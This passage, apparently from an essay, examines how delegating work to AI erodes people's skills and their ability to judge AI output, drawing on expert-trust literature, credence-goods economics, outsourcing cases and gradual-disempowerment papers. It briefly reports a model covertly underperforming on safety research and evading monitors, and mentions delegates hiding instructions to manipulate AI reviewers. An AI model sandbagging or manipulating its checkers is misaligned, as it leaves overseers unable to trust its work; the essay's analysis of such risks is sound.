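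We can apply the option value test to the rule by assuming that the value of work equals the skill behind it and that people would otherwise delegate everything. The rule lowers average output from 0.90 to 0.781 while the AI works, and raises it from 0.159 to 0.305 when the AI fails. Purely as insurance, the rule is therefore worthwhile only if the AI is out of action at least about 45 percent of the time. It would be worthwhile at a much lower failure rate where the work matters far more during a failure, as it does in a cockpit.

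The paper's most alarming claim is that removing the AI would not bring the skill back. It estimates that someone starting from zero would need about 2,000 steps of full practice to reach a skill of 0.5, and that a society which delegated for a decade would need centuries to recover. This doesn't follow from the equations. The figure of 2,000 is 1/(αε), with α at its usual 0.05 and ε at 0.01, and it ignores that learning speeds up as skill returns. Solving the first equation with x = 0 gives about 92 steps, and elsewhere the paper gives 77.8 time units for recovery at the same ε. With β at its usual 0.03, someone who delegates everything falls from 0.8 to 0.1 in about 69 steps, and if she then does all the work herself, she is back at 0.8 in about another 69.

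Even the 92 steps depend on the assumption, built into the factor s + ε, that learning requires existing skill. If we drop that factor, so that practice alone is enough, she reaches 0.5 in about 14 steps. The assumption is reasonable for some subjects, since nobody can learn calculus without algebra. But beginners do become experts with the help of teachers and textbooks, and Bahrick's Spanish speakers kept far more than a hundredth of what they knew. Park and colleagues allow for this by suggesting an ε of up to 0.25 for individuals and reserving 0.01 for institutions that have lost their training programs, so the slow recovery is mainly a warning about losing teachers.

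The data behind the model are thin. For each of four fields, the paper estimates a rate of forgetting from a single reported decline, and a curve with one adjustable rate can always fit one point. For aviation, it treats a finding that 38 percent of pilots failed certain tasks as a 38 percent loss of skill over 240 months, though a pilot can fail a task after losing only a little skill. A fuller comparison with math scores in 15 countries uses the spread of the internet as a stand-in for delegation, but much else changed in schools between 2003 and 2022. None of these data follow people who stopped delegating, so they can't test whether skills recover. The paper treats the threshold as a hypothesis.

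### Keeping the skill in a few people

Someone who accepts all this may still say that most people can safely forget how to do a task, as long as a few remember. Appiah gave this answer, with his example of a handful of sailors who can steady a fleet. The argument is strong where one person's skill can cover for many others.

Suppose ten people are in the position of the two-period example, and one of them keeps in practice for all ten at a cost of 1. If their delegates fail at different times, she can step in each time, so the break-even chance of failure drops from one in six to roughly one in sixty. If all ten delegates fail at once, she can do only one person's work, so the break-even chance stays at one in six. Ten people who rely on the same AI system are closer to this second case, unless the person who kept in practice has time to teach the others.

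How many people need to keep a skill also depends on how quickly one of them can be reached. A ship that loses GPS in mid-ocean can wait while its one trained navigator takes a sighting, but an airliner that loses its autopilot can't send for a pilot who has kept in practice, so every crew needs the skill. The person who keeps in practice does all the work while nine others share the benefit, so such arrangements usually need the support of an employer or a navy. Appiah suggests that offices hold regular drills in which staff have to challenge the machine, much as pilots go back to the simulator.

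### Commitments that people can't undo

Many of the best things people do are irreversible. Parents can't undo having a child, and Edward VIII could hardly have reversed his abdication. Often the benefit depends on not keeping a way out. A couple who both expect to stay together may buy a house or move abroad for one partner's job, which would be foolish if either were thinking of leaving.

The formula can account for this if c includes everything a person gives up to keep her options open, including the hours of practice. For the family, c includes the lawn and the free mornings. If c in the two-period example were 2 instead of 1, the break-even chance of failure would rise from one in six to one in three, and letting the skill go would be better. An irreversible step is a mistake only if the lost option was worth more than what the person gained by giving it up.

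Vallier thinks some loss of skill is acceptable as long as people can still contest what an AI tells them and "exit when you need to". This standard is too strict if exit means doing the work oneself again, because the family would fail it. But the family can leave a bad grocer for a better one, and for most purposes that is enough. Being able to switch between AI systems could also be enough. If three systems each have a 0.2 chance of failing, and they fail independently, the chance that all three fail together is 0.008, far below one in six. If they share a flaw, that chance could be as high as 0.2. Being able to switch helps only someone who notices that her current system has failed.

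## Losing the capacity to judge the delegate

A person can notice that a delegate has failed only if she can tell good work from bad, and she may lose that ability along with the skill itself. Socrates asks whether people can judge a skill they don't have in Plato's *Charmides*, after Critias suggests that temperance means knowing what one knows and what one doesn't. Socrates sees the appeal, since people with that knowledge would do only what they understood and hand everything else to those who understood it. But he argues that to tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one, such a person would have to examine what the doctor says and does about health and disease, which only someone who knew medicine could follow. He concludes that only a craftsman can recognize a fellow craftsman.

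### Trusting experts without being one

The philosopher John Hardwig accepted much of this and still thought it rational to rely on experts. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), he admits he believes that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car stalled because of its carburetor, with no evidence of his own for either. He had good reasons to think that someone else had good reasons. If he insisted on working everything out for himself, his beliefs would be cruder and less reliable. Scientists rely on each other in the same way. Hardwig describes a 1983 physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in it.

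Hardwig thought a layman could spot only the more obvious quacks. The layman can ask other doctors which cardiologist is good, but then he is relying on them too. A chain of trust like this is sound only if it ends with someone who has the evidence. On Hardwig's account, nearly everyone is unable to judge nearly all the experts they depend on, and this is usually harmless. So whether a person who can't judge her delegate is in a trap also depends on whether anyone else can judge it.

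Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, thought that laymen could do somewhat better than Hardwig allowed. He asked how a novice could choose between two experts who disagree, and listed five kinds of evidence:

- **Arguments.** The novice usually can't check an expert's premises, but she may notice that one expert answers every objection and the other doesn't.
- **Agreement.** She can find out how many other experts take each side.
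- **Appraisals by other experts.** These include degrees and licenses.
- **Interests and biases.** Goldman cites a study of reports on new cancer drugs. Of the reports that nonprofit organizations had paid for, 38 percent reached unfavorable conclusions, against 5 percent of those that drug companies had paid for.
- **Track records.** Goldman thought these might be the novice's best evidence.

A novice who can't check an expert's answers when they are given can still learn from the expert's track record, because some answers become easy to check later. Few people today could work out whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone in Santa Fe that day will know. Someone who keeps getting such predictions right must know something that other people don't. The same is true of a mechanic whose customers drive away in working cars.

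Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, agrees that people use this kind of evidence, but thinks it only helps them extend trust from sources they already trust to new ones. Agreement among experts counts for little if they are all copying one another, and people who deny climate change accuse climate scientists of doing that. To answer them, a layman would have to know how much climate scientists ought to rely on each other's work, which takes expertise in the field. When laymen judge by arguments, Levy expects a well-prepared debater to outshine a genuine expert who isn't good at debating. His objection is much weaker for the eclipse and the repaired car, where anyone can see the result.

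### Bread, wine and legal advice

Economists classify goods by when a buyer can judge their quality. Dulleck and Kerschbamer explain in *The Economics of Credence Goods* that a buyer can judge a search good, such as clothing, by inspecting it before buying, but an experience good, such as wine, only after trying it. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods, whose quality the buyer can't judge even after using them. Car repairs are a typical example. If a mechanic replaces an engine that needed only a small adjustment, the owner can't tell from the running car that the replacement was unnecessary.

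Most food is an experience good, so a family that has stopped growing its own can still judge what it buys by eating it. But the family can't taste lead or pesticide. In the 1850s the physician Arthur Hill Hassall tested London bread and found many loaves contained alum, which bakers used to whiten the bread. Buying bread is easier now partly because inspectors check for things customers can't taste.

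Medical and legal advice is harder to judge by results. A patient who recovers might have recovered anyway, and a client who loses in court may have had an excellent lawyer and a hopeless case. A client can't see how well a will works, because it takes effect only after the client dies.

Knowledge seems to affect the service people get from experts. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) cites a Swiss finding that the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. Perhaps surgeons are less willing to propose unnecessary operations to people who would recognize that they are unnecessary. Doctors' families may also be healthier than average, which would explain part of the gap.

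Dulleck and Kerschbamer point out that a customer who can make the diagnosis herself may have no credence problem. So whether something is a credence good depends partly on who is buying it, and delegation can change what the buyer is able to judge. When the analyst first delegated her reports to an AI system, she could read one and see what was wrong with it. If she loses that ability, the same report becomes a credence good for her.

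### How lost judgment hides itself

Suppose a delegate makes 4 serious errors in every 100 tasks. A checker who is in practice catches most of them, but after some years without practice she misses most of them.

| Per 100 tasks | In practice | Out of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Errors the delegate makes | 4 | 4 |
| Errors the checker catches | 3 | 1 |
| Errors that slip through | 1 | 3 |

The delegate is no better than before and the harm has tripled, but the checker sees only the middle row. The errors she sees have fallen from 3 to 1, so the delegate seems to have improved a great deal. If she responds to what she sees, she will delegate more and check less. The analyst's return on delegating also fell as her skill faded, but here the return appears to rise.

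In general, if the delegate makes e errors and she catches a fraction c of them, she sees ec errors and misses e(1 − c). When ec falls, either the delegate has improved or she has become worse at checking, and she can't tell which from that number alone. Both may be true, since AI systems keep improving. Suppose the delegate's errors fall from 4 to 2 per 100 tasks while c falls from 0.75 to 0.25. She now sees 0.5 errors per 100 tasks instead of 3, but misses 1.5 instead of 1, so she is worse off even though the delegate is twice as reliable. It would have to be three times as reliable to make up for her decline. If it made only 1 error per 100 tasks, she could stop checking altogether and be no worse off than at the start, though she would have no way of knowing this.

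Some of the errors will surface later, when a client complains or a contract turns out to be void. Until then, institutions can mistake the loss for progress, just as she does. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (Yao, 2026) describes schools that receive cleaner essays and hospitals that receive more complete discharge summaries. The problem shows only when a student can't defend her claim or a doctor can't reconstruct the reasons for a recommendation. A good essay used to be evidence that its author understood the subject, and a school that still treats it as evidence will certify people who don't understand it.

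A checker can measure c by having someone plant errors in the work. Airports test baggage screeners this way, by adding images of weapons to the X-ray pictures. If the checker finds 5 of 20 planted errors, she is catching about a quarter, so she probably misses three real errors for each one she catches. But the planted errors have to resemble real ones, so whoever writes them must still know what a serious error looks like.

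A delegate's failures may also be harder to find than ordinary mistakes. OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) that its GPT-6 Astra model had done worse work on some safety research without disclosing it, and that the company's monitors mostly missed it.

### How much practice judging takes

Aristotle argued in the *Politics* that people can judge a craft without practicing it. The person who lives in a house, he observed, judges it better than the builder, and a guest judges a dinner better than the cook. Someone who has never cooked can tell that a soup is too salty because she can taste the salt. But a legal argument can be clear, persuasive and accurate in every sentence and still fail because it omits a case that the other side will raise. To notice a gap like that, a reviewer has to know what belongs there, which usually takes a lot of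 practice.

Keeping the ability to judge work doesn't necessarily require doing it. Editors judge novels they couldn't write, and coaches correct athletes who are far better than they ever were. But they judge all the time, and they often learn whether they were right when the book finds readers or the athlete wins. An analyst who delegates her reports to AI might keep her judgment by reviewing them, as long as she finds out which errors she missed. Without that feedback, she mostly gets practice in approving reports rather than in judging them.

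Tomašev and colleagues warn of a future in which people can delegate but cannot accurately judge the results. They suggest giving people some tasks that would otherwise go to AI, and asking reviewers to write down their reasons or list the ways a decision could go wrong before they approve it. They would require this extra effort from reviewers mainly when the stakes or the uncertainty are high, because reviewers who have to do it too often may start approving things automatically.

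Tomašev and colleagues are also concerned about beginners. In many jobs, people acquire judgment by doing narrow, repetitive tasks, the kind most likely to go to AI first. A junior lawyer who never does these tasks won't lose any skill, so tests for skill decline won't detect the problem. But twenty years later she may be the senior partner who checks the work, without the judgment those tasks would have taught her. They propose giving juniors tasks slightly beyond their present ability, with AI help that gradually decreases.

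### Checking a proof without being able to find it

In some fields, checking work takes far less skill than doing it. In 1903 the mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is not a prime number by multiplying 193,707,721 by 761,838,257,287 on a blackboard. He said finding those two numbers had taken him three years of Sundays. Anyone who can do long multiplication can confirm that he was right.

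Most proofs are much harder to check than that, but a computer can check one if someone writes it in a formal language. A proof assistant such as Lean tests every step against fixed rules of logic. In 1998, Thomas Hales submitted a proof about the densest way to stack spheres. The referees worked on it for years and reported that they were 99 percent certain it was correct. Hales and his colleagues then wrote a version that a computer could check, finishing in 2014. AI systems can now write such proofs too. Tomašev and colleagues call this kind of delegation "trustless", because the user doesn't have to trust whoever produced the work.

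Someone still has to judge whether the formal statement matches what was intended. Suppose a programmer asks for a proof that her program always returns a list in alphabetical order. A program that always returns an empty list passes, because an empty list is never out of order. She also needed to ask for proof that the returned list contains the same names as the original. Noticing this omission takes some skill, though much less than writing the proof.

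Tomašev and colleagues want delegators to split a task until each part can be checked. This suits software, where each part can have its own tests. A law firm could likewise confirm that every case in a brief exists and that every quotation is accurate. It would then know that the parts were sound, but not whether the brief had missed the best argument.

Even in mathematics, people want more from a paper than a correct proof. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, requires each paper submitted to its 2027 edition to come with a video of an author explaining the work. The program committee justifies this in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) by arguing that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. A computer can confirm that a theorem is true, but a field also needs people who know why it is true to decide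 which problems and definitions are worth pursuing next. A recorded talk is a weak test of understanding, since viewers can't interrupt with a question, and Goldman warned that a polished manner is a poor guide to knowledge. But the test is easy to administer, and an author who can't explain the paper at all will have trouble making a video.

### Buyers who could no longer judge

Governments have delegated work and then had trouble judging it. The political scientist Donald Kettl argued in *Sharing Power* (1993) that a government which relies on contractors has to be a "smart buyer" that knows what to buy, whom to buy it from and what it has bought. He found that American agencies often fell short. In the Superfund program for cleaning up toxic waste, for example, the Environmental Protection Agency depended heavily on contractors and struggled to supervise them. An agency that contracts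 out its technical work may lose the engineers who used to do it, and then need a contractor's help to write the next contract.

In 2002 the US Coast Guard hired a joint venture of Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman to modernize its fleet. The companies were to manage the program as well as supply the ships, partly because the Coast Guard had too few people to run something so large. One of the first projects lengthened eight patrol boats from 110 to 123 feet. Their hulls buckled, and the Coast Guard took all eight out of service in 2006. The shipbuilder had given the Coast Guard a figure for hull strength about twice the true one. The Coast Guard later took over management of the program and built up its own staff. Trevor Brown, Matthew Potoski and David Van Slyke examine the program in *Complex Contracting* (2013).

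In *The Big Con* (2023), Mariana Mazzucato and Rosie Collington argue more broadly that governments which rely on consulting firms stop learning how to do the work themselves. These books concentrate on troubled programs, so they don't show how often outsourcing ends this way. Outsourcing often goes well for services like garbage collection, where a city can learn most of what it needs to know by checking whether the bins have been emptied.

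Some companies take care to avoid this problem. In a 2001 study, Stefano Brusoni, Andrea Prencipe and Keith Pavitt found that aircraft engine makers bought parts of their control systems from suppliers but kept engineers who understood those parts. Toyota went further, according to a study by Christina Ahmadjian and James Lincoln from the same year. It had long bought its electronics from its supplier Denso, but in the late 1980s it opened its own electronics plant, partly to understand the technology well enough to be an informed customer.

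Keeping some work in house costs money, because a small plant is usually less efficient than a large one. The analyst faces the same trade-off. Suppose that to stay in practice she has to do 10 of every 100 tasks herself and loses 5 units on each, for a total of 50. If practice lets her catch three quarters of the errors instead of one quarter, and that means about two more errors caught, it is worth doing if a serious error would lose her more than about 25 units. This practice helps whenever she catches an error she would otherwise have missed, so it can be worthwhile even with a delegate that never stops working, whereas practice as insurance helps only if the delegate breaks down.

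### Letting others do the judging

Most people won't keep practicing most of the tasks they delegate, but they may not need to if they can rely on track records, competition, second opinions or other AI systems.

Track records work well where results become visible, as in Goldman's eclipse example. Where they don't, a record counts only the errors that users catch, so it improves if users get worse at checking. Tomašev and colleagues add that an AI agent could build a good reputation by accepting only easy, low-risk tasks. They suggest replacing a single score with separate credentials for particular skills, but whoever issues those credentials has to be able to judge the skill.

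Competition gives sellers a reason to improve whatever their customers can see. Chiu and Karni (2020), in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, model a competitive market whose customers can't assess the service they need before or after buying it, and prove that it has no equilibrium without fraud. In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's more hopeful model, prices can make sellers behave honestly if customers are alike and it is much cheaper to get the diagnosis and the treatment from the same expert. The customer must also be able to verify which treatment she got, or the law must hold the seller liable for inadequate treatment. A driver can check that a part was replaced by asking for the old one back. Liability works if a court can tell that the treatment was inadequate, which is easy when a car won't start and much harder when the service is advice.

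Expert customers can also protect other customers if the seller can't tell the two groups apart. A surgeon usually knows when his patient is a doctor, but an AI company sells much the same model to lawyers and to people who have never read a contract. When the lawyers complain about the model's mistakes, the company has a reason to fix them for everybody. This protection lasts only while enough lawyers can still spot the mistakes.

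Goldman showed that the value of a second opinion depends heavily on whether it is independent of the first. Suppose an adviser approves 80 percent of sound contracts and 20 percent of unsound ones. If a client thinks her contract has a 50 percent chance of being sound, she can raise that estimate to 80 percent once he approves it. If a second adviser of the same quality, whose mistakes are unrelated to the first one's, also approves it, she can raise it to about 94 percent. But if the second adviser always agrees with the first, her estimate stays at 80 percent. His opinion also adds nothing if he sometimes disagrees but is just as likely to agree when the first adviser is wrong as when the first adviser is right.

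Two copies of one AI model are close to this case, and models from different companies may share some mistakes because they learned from similar text.

Using one AI system to check another is the most promising of these replies, because the checker doesn't get out of practice. If it catches three errors in four, it does as well as the practiced human. But if two of the delegate's four errors come from a misunderstanding that the checker shares, it misses both and catches on average 1.5 of the other two. It therefore misses 2.5 errors, nearly as many as the human who is out of practice. Tomašev and colleagues also point out that a malicious delegate could hide instructions in its work to manipulate an AI reviewer.

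To find out whether the two systems share a misunderstanding, someone has to recognize an error that both missed. A few specialists could do this for millions of users by testing the checker on difficult cases and publishing the results. As the checkers improve, fewer people will have to judge them, and less often. But this is safe only if some of those people don't depend on the systems they are judging, because otherwise there is nobody at the end of Hardwig's chain.

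### Conditions for accountable delegation

Yao asks what people would still need to be able to do if AI carried out every task perfectly. The harm in the earlier example would disappear because there would be no errors to catch. But Yao argues that someone would still have to decide which tasks were worth doing and whose interests should count. Late in the *Charmides*, Socrates imagines a city where experts do everything, so the shoes are well made and the ships are safe, and similarly concludes that people would still need knowledge of good and evil to live well.

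According to Yao, delegation remains accountable when people can still do the following:

- **Shape the goals.** A school can decide whether it wants higher test scores or more curious students, for example.
- **Connect the result to reasons they can use.** A patient doesn't have to understand how a diagnostic model works, but she should be able to find out why its recommendation fits her case.
- **Object and obtain a remedy.** A complaint has to be able to change the outcome.
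- **Take part in the relevant practices.** Junior doctors learn how to handle uncertainty by attending discussions of difficult cases.
- **Fall back on something else** when the dependence becomes dangerous.

No single person has to meet all of these conditions, and they should be stricter when more is at stake. Yao makes a philosophical argument and doesn't measure whether delegation that meets them turns out better. The family that buys its food can choose its meals, read the labels, return a bad loaf and go to another shop, but it takes no part in farming. If the fourth condition required everyone to take part, it would rule out most of modern life. Yao avoids this by letting different people meet different conditions, but doesn't specify how many have to take part, or how high the stakes must be before a few specialists are no longer enough.

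Yao asks for more than Hardwig, who thought it enough that somebody had the evidence. A public agency may send an applicant a correct decision even though nobody she can reach can explain the rule behind it. The agency may employ experts who understand the rule, but that doesn't help her challenge it. Experts also need the power to act on what they know. Some of the Coast Guard's own engineers doubted the longer hulls before the work began, but they had no power to stop it.

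## Whether an AI is a delegate like a farmer or a doctor

A person who stops growing food and treating her own illnesses relies on farmers and doctors. They can do what she has forgotten how to do, they want something from her in return, and each looks after only one part of her life. They also leave her to decide what to do once she is fed and healthy. AI systems may differ from farmers and doctors on every one of these points. If so, the objection's fourth premise, that delegating to AI is the same kind of process as dividing labor among people, is doubtful.

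### Where the skill goes

The tribe in Smith's example kept its hunting skill after the bow-maker gave up hunting, because everyone else still hunted. But when the analyst and all her colleagues hand their reports to an AI system, no one else takes up writing them. Eventually there may be no one left who can write a good report, even if the AI system produces plenty of them.

Simpler machines have also made skills disappear. Appiah mentions telegraph operators who were fluent in dots and dashes, and printers who set type on linotype machines. Their crafts disappeared along with the equipment, and hardly anyone is worse off, because there is nothing left to use them on. Society can lose a skill entirely without harm if no one will need it again. We should worry about losing the skills that people still need to check the AI's work or take its place.

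People will keep some skills because they enjoy using them. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, yet Chess.com passed 100 million members in 2022. Few people enjoy reviewing leases, so few will keep up that skill by choice.

Employers may accept lower output to maintain other skills. *Managing the Human Fallback* models a firm that decides how much to involve an employee in work the AI does better. Involving her lowers output today but builds her skill. If employees can't leave, the firm involves them only so that they can do the work if the AI fails, and it involves the weakest most because they have the most to learn. If they can leave, the firm has a second reason to involve them, because good workers prefer jobs that improve their skills. It may then focus on people who are already nearly as good as the AI. Some employers have adopted similar rules. Shell, for example, requires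 employees early in their careers to frame a problem themselves before they use AI.

This is a decent reply, but an employee can take her skill to a competitor. In the model, one of two identical firms may end up training workers while the other hires from the same pool. The first reason also disappears if the AI never fails.

A bigger difficulty is that skills pass from one generation to the next through work. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) models novices who pick up hard-to-describe skills by working alongside experts. Better automation of entry-level work raises output at first. But if it moves novices away from the most productive experts, it can reduce growth and welfare later, even if there are as many entry-level jobs as before. Technology that lets more novices work with those experts has the opposite effect.

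Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, describe a loss that could affect AI users of any age. A doctor who works through a difficult case learns about her patient and adds a little to doctors' general knowledge. If an AI system gives her a good answer, she has less reason to make the effort, and other doctors lose her contribution. In this model, general knowledge can eventually vanish even while each person gets excellent advice. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026), an appraisal of the model, stresses that this happens only if people cut their effort sharply once AI meets their immediate needs.

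The model also assumes that AI adds nothing to shared knowledge, which is already false in mathematics, where AI systems have proved new theorems. One proposed remedy, described in a summary by the MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative, is a temporary moratorium on AI agents followed by a permanent cap on their accuracy. This looks drastic because patients would get worse advice now to prevent a collapse that may never happen if AI adds to shared knowledge. Better sharing of what people learn always helps in the model and doesn't require making AI advice less accurate.

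Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model has no overlapping generations, and so no grandmothers to pass on what they know. Ide's model does have overlapping generations, but having experts is not enough to pass on knowledge if the novices work somewhere else.

Many people can still write reports, diagnose patients and draft contracts without AI, and many of them have decades left in their careers. Society would lose these skills mainly when the people who have them retire without successors. A fall in the number of trainees who learn to work without AI would therefore be a better warning sign than a decline in one analyst's writing.

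### What the delegate needs from its users

An AI system doesn't need to earn a living, but the company that sells it needs customers. Subscribers to today's systems can cancel and go to a competitor, so they have much the same hold over the company as shoppers have over a baker. But that hold depends on having money to spend. Most people earn theirs by doing work that somebody else needs, and AI could take over that work too.

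Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) start from this dependence in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that people influence economies and states partly through explicit means, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because institutions can't run without them. A government that lets its people starve loses taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, so it has a reason to look after them even if it doesn't care about them. This reason weakens as AI takes over the work. Losses of economic and political influence can also reinforce each other, because people with less money have less say in politics, and a government that doesn't need their work has less reason to protect their incomes. This could happen without any AI system seeking power, through many separate decisions to use AI where it is cheaper or better than a human worker. Kulveit and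 colleagues think the loss of influence could be permanent.

*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares a government funded by taxes on AI with one funded by oil. Neither depends much on its citizens' work, so neither has much incentive to serve them. The comparison is suggestive, but political scientists disagree about how much harm oil money does. Norway has a lot of oil money and serves its citizens well, perhaps because it was a stable democracy long before it found oil. If so, the paper is right to recommend taxing AI early, while governments still need workers.

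In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson replies that humans will still own capital, so if AI does all the work, the income will go to the people who own that capital. They can have AI systems invest it for them, and governments can tax it. He expects a few people to hold most of the power, rather than humans losing it altogether. He grants that everyone could lose power even if AI systems reliably did what people wanted, but he guesses that this is a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI that doesn't do what people want.

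This is little comfort to anyone outside the small group. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) notes that the ability to work is naturally spread across people, because nobody can accumulate brains, while a few people own most of the capital. A person who loses her savings can still earn a living if others need her work, but someone who lives on a state benefit has nothing to fall back on if the state stops paying it.

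Income can also belong to a person in name only. Britain still collects taxes in the King's name, but he doesn't decide how to spend them. Davidson could answer that English kings lost much of their power through a civil war and a revolution, so they almost certainly noticed the loss.

Jedlička's main issue in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) is also whether people would notice and resist. He objects that accounts like Kulveit and colleagues' include feedback that speeds up the loss of influence but leave out feedback that would slow it, such as political movements and open conflict. This is a fair criticism of a forecast, because people who are losing their livelihoods will probably object. But a strike only hurts an employer who needs the strikers' work, so workers will have less to bargain with if they wait until AI does most of that work.

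### What comparative advantage doesn't guarantee

Comparative advantage does not settle this worry. It shows that people can gain from trade even with a partner who is better at everything, but only compared with what they could have without trade. The cook who swapped meals for reports was willing to give more meals for a report once her own writing had declined. In the model by Huang and Vishnoi, a person who delegates drifts toward the level of skill she would have without practice. As her skill declines, comparative advantage guarantees her less and less, because even a poor deal is better than what she could do alone.

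Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, works out what people would earn if computers could do all valuable work. Computing power would still be limited, so an employer would still pay a person for the computing power she saved him. Her wage could be at most

W = A × C

where C is the computing power it takes to replace her in the most demanding work she can do, and A is what a unit of computing power could earn elsewhere. Suppose that replacing a bookkeeper for a day takes ten units and each unit could earn $20. Nobody would then pay her more than $200 a day. If a better program needs only two units, the limit falls to $40.

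A low wage can still buy a lot if AI has made most things cheap. Restrepo proves that, in his model, workers as a group would earn at least as much as they did before AI. If a representative sample of them could produce more by working in the old way in a zone without AI than they earned outside it, the economy could raise its output by moving them there. But Restrepo assumes that competitive markets already arrange work to maximize output, so the workers must already be earning at least that much.

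This proof assumes that the people in the zone still know how to work without AI, because Restrepo keeps everyone's skills fixed. Suppose wages averaged $200 a day before AI, but after twenty years of delegating to it, people could produce only $120 a day without it. The proof would then guarantee an average wage of only $120 a day. The loss of skills would lower this guaranteed minimum even if nobody set up such a zone.

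The people in the zone would also need land and energy. Restrepo acknowledges that the argument fails if they have to compete with the AI economy for scarce resources like these, though he expects AI to help expand the supply. Horses show what can go wrong. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 26 million around 1915 to about 3 million by 1960. Horses could still pull plows, but that work no longer covered the price of their feed. *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless* argues that people are in a better position because they can use new technology, own AI systems and spend the gains on things other people make. But its author agrees with a commenter that comparative advantage guarantees people work, but not that the work will pay enough to feed them.

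Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) write in *Discussion* that the benefit to workers is "much less assured" than Restrepo thinks. Restrepo compares full automation with no automation, but today's workers already benefit from partial automation and could lose some of those gains. They also doubt that computing power could ever replace athletes, since people watch sports partly to see other humans struggle. Restrepo agrees that people may keep doing some work, such as hospitality and live performance, but he does not agree that this would make wages rise.

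Workers can also gain as a group while some of them lose a lot. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) models an economy in which total output grows while wages fall in absolute terms for the workers whom AI can replace. A tax on workers whose wages AI raises could leave everybody better off. But as AI improved, the tax would have to take a growing share of those wages to keep the gap in take-home pay from widening.

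Restrepo says that if half of all people stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but in the economy he describes, nobody would miss them. People there would lose the protection that the butcher and the baker have, which is that others need them. Neither his model nor Kulveit's argument is a reason to think that the analyst loses this protection by delegating her own reports while employers still need her and most other people.

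### A delegate for every kind of task

Someone who uses a calculator still has to decide what to calculate. A general assistant can make that decision, do the arithmetic and write the email that reports the result, so it may change which tasks a person keeps.

Suppose the analyst's report has three parts, and she spends ten minutes briefing and checking the AI on the first and ten more on the last. The middle part would take her ten minutes to write or fifteen to delegate, so she writes it, and the report takes thirty minutes of her time. But if the AI writes all three parts in one run, she can check the result in twenty minutes, so she delegates even the part she was better at. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) proves that this can happen however large the human's advantage on the middle step is, if the steps around it suit AI well enough. When handing work back and forth takes time,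 it can be a mistake for her to keep what she does relatively well, as comparative advantage seemed to imply she should.

The same thing can happen outside work, as one writer found after making two hundred small decisions to let an assistant decide. One evening, the tired writer asked a phone where to eat and had a good meal. Later that week, the writer tried to list the decisions they had made and couldn't clearly separate them from the ones they had only approved. The writer thinks every success makes the assistant look more reliable and unaided judgment seem less worth the trouble. This leads to more delegation and less practice, and better advice makes the habit stronger.

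The writer estimates about an 80 percent chance that successful delegation leads to more delegation, and a 40 percent chance of serious long-term disempowerment. The first estimate rests on one person's observation of their own habits, but it seems reasonable and may even be too low, since people also go back to a baker whose bread they like. The second is a guess, as the writer says. The gap between the estimates matters more than either number because it means delegation could keep growing without doing harm.

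Delegates who handle many kinds of decisions aren't new, either. An executive's personal assistant may choose the restaurant, reword the letters and decide who gets an appointment. The executive doesn't usually lose his judgment, because he spends the day using it on other work. But a human assistant has to be paid, so few people have one, and those who do save the assistant's time for tasks worth the wage. Asking an AI system one more question costs almost nothing, so people can afford to delegate even small choices, such as which sandwich to order.

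The AI systems people use today therefore do differ from a farmer or a doctor in breadth, which makes over-delegation easier but not inevitable. A person can use a general assistant as narrowly as a calculator. The writer still asks for advice on major life decisions, but tries to write a first draft before asking and admits to not always doing so.

The risk is greater if she also asks the assistant which decisions to hand over. Someone who hires an accountant, a doctor and a gardener has to divide up the work herself, so she regularly has a chance to ask whether she wants to keep some of it. Using a single assistant for everything could remove those chances too.

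### Advice about what to want

Some skills may matter too much to hand over, whoever the delegate is. Appiah separates losses of skill by what they do to people:

- **Benign de-skilling** removes drudgery or skills that have lost their use. A neuroscientist he knows lets AI draft the routine parts of grant proposals and spends the time on research.
- **Erosive de-skilling** wears away basic abilities with no gain to make up for it, and can leave people without a reserve skill in an emergency.
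- **Constitutive de-skilling** wears away capacities such as judgment, imagination and empathy, which he thinks make people who they are. Someone who always picks from a chatbot's suggested replies might slowly stop looking for words of her own.

The same loss of skill can be classified in more than one way. Appiah retells the sociologist Richard Sennett's account of a Boston bakery where Greek bakers in the 1970s judged the bread by smell and sight, and their successors in the 1990s tapped icons on a screen. The bread was still good, nobody had to work with the old ovens that burned the bakers' arms, and a wider mix of people could do the job. But the new workers didn't feel that they were bakers. A customer could call this loss benign, but a baker who had built his life around the craft might disagree.

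*The fundamental skills approach to deskilling* gives a more definite list of what people should keep: the general ability to make informed decisions about their lives, the skills that democratic decision-making requires, and capacities that AI can't simulate, in which it includes moral thinking. By this standard, nobody should let a language model choose whom they date. The abstract mentions four arguments, which concern unhealthy dependence, the possibility of an electromagnetic pulse, the value of autonomy, and the right to an open future.

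The risk of an electromagnetic pulse is a weak reason for singling out these skills. A pulse that destroyed electronics would soon empty the shops too, so it is at least as good a reason to keep growing our own food. AI's inability to simulate some things is also a weak reason, because the number of such things may keep shrinking. The argument from autonomy is more promising, since it would still apply if AI made excellent decisions and never broke down.

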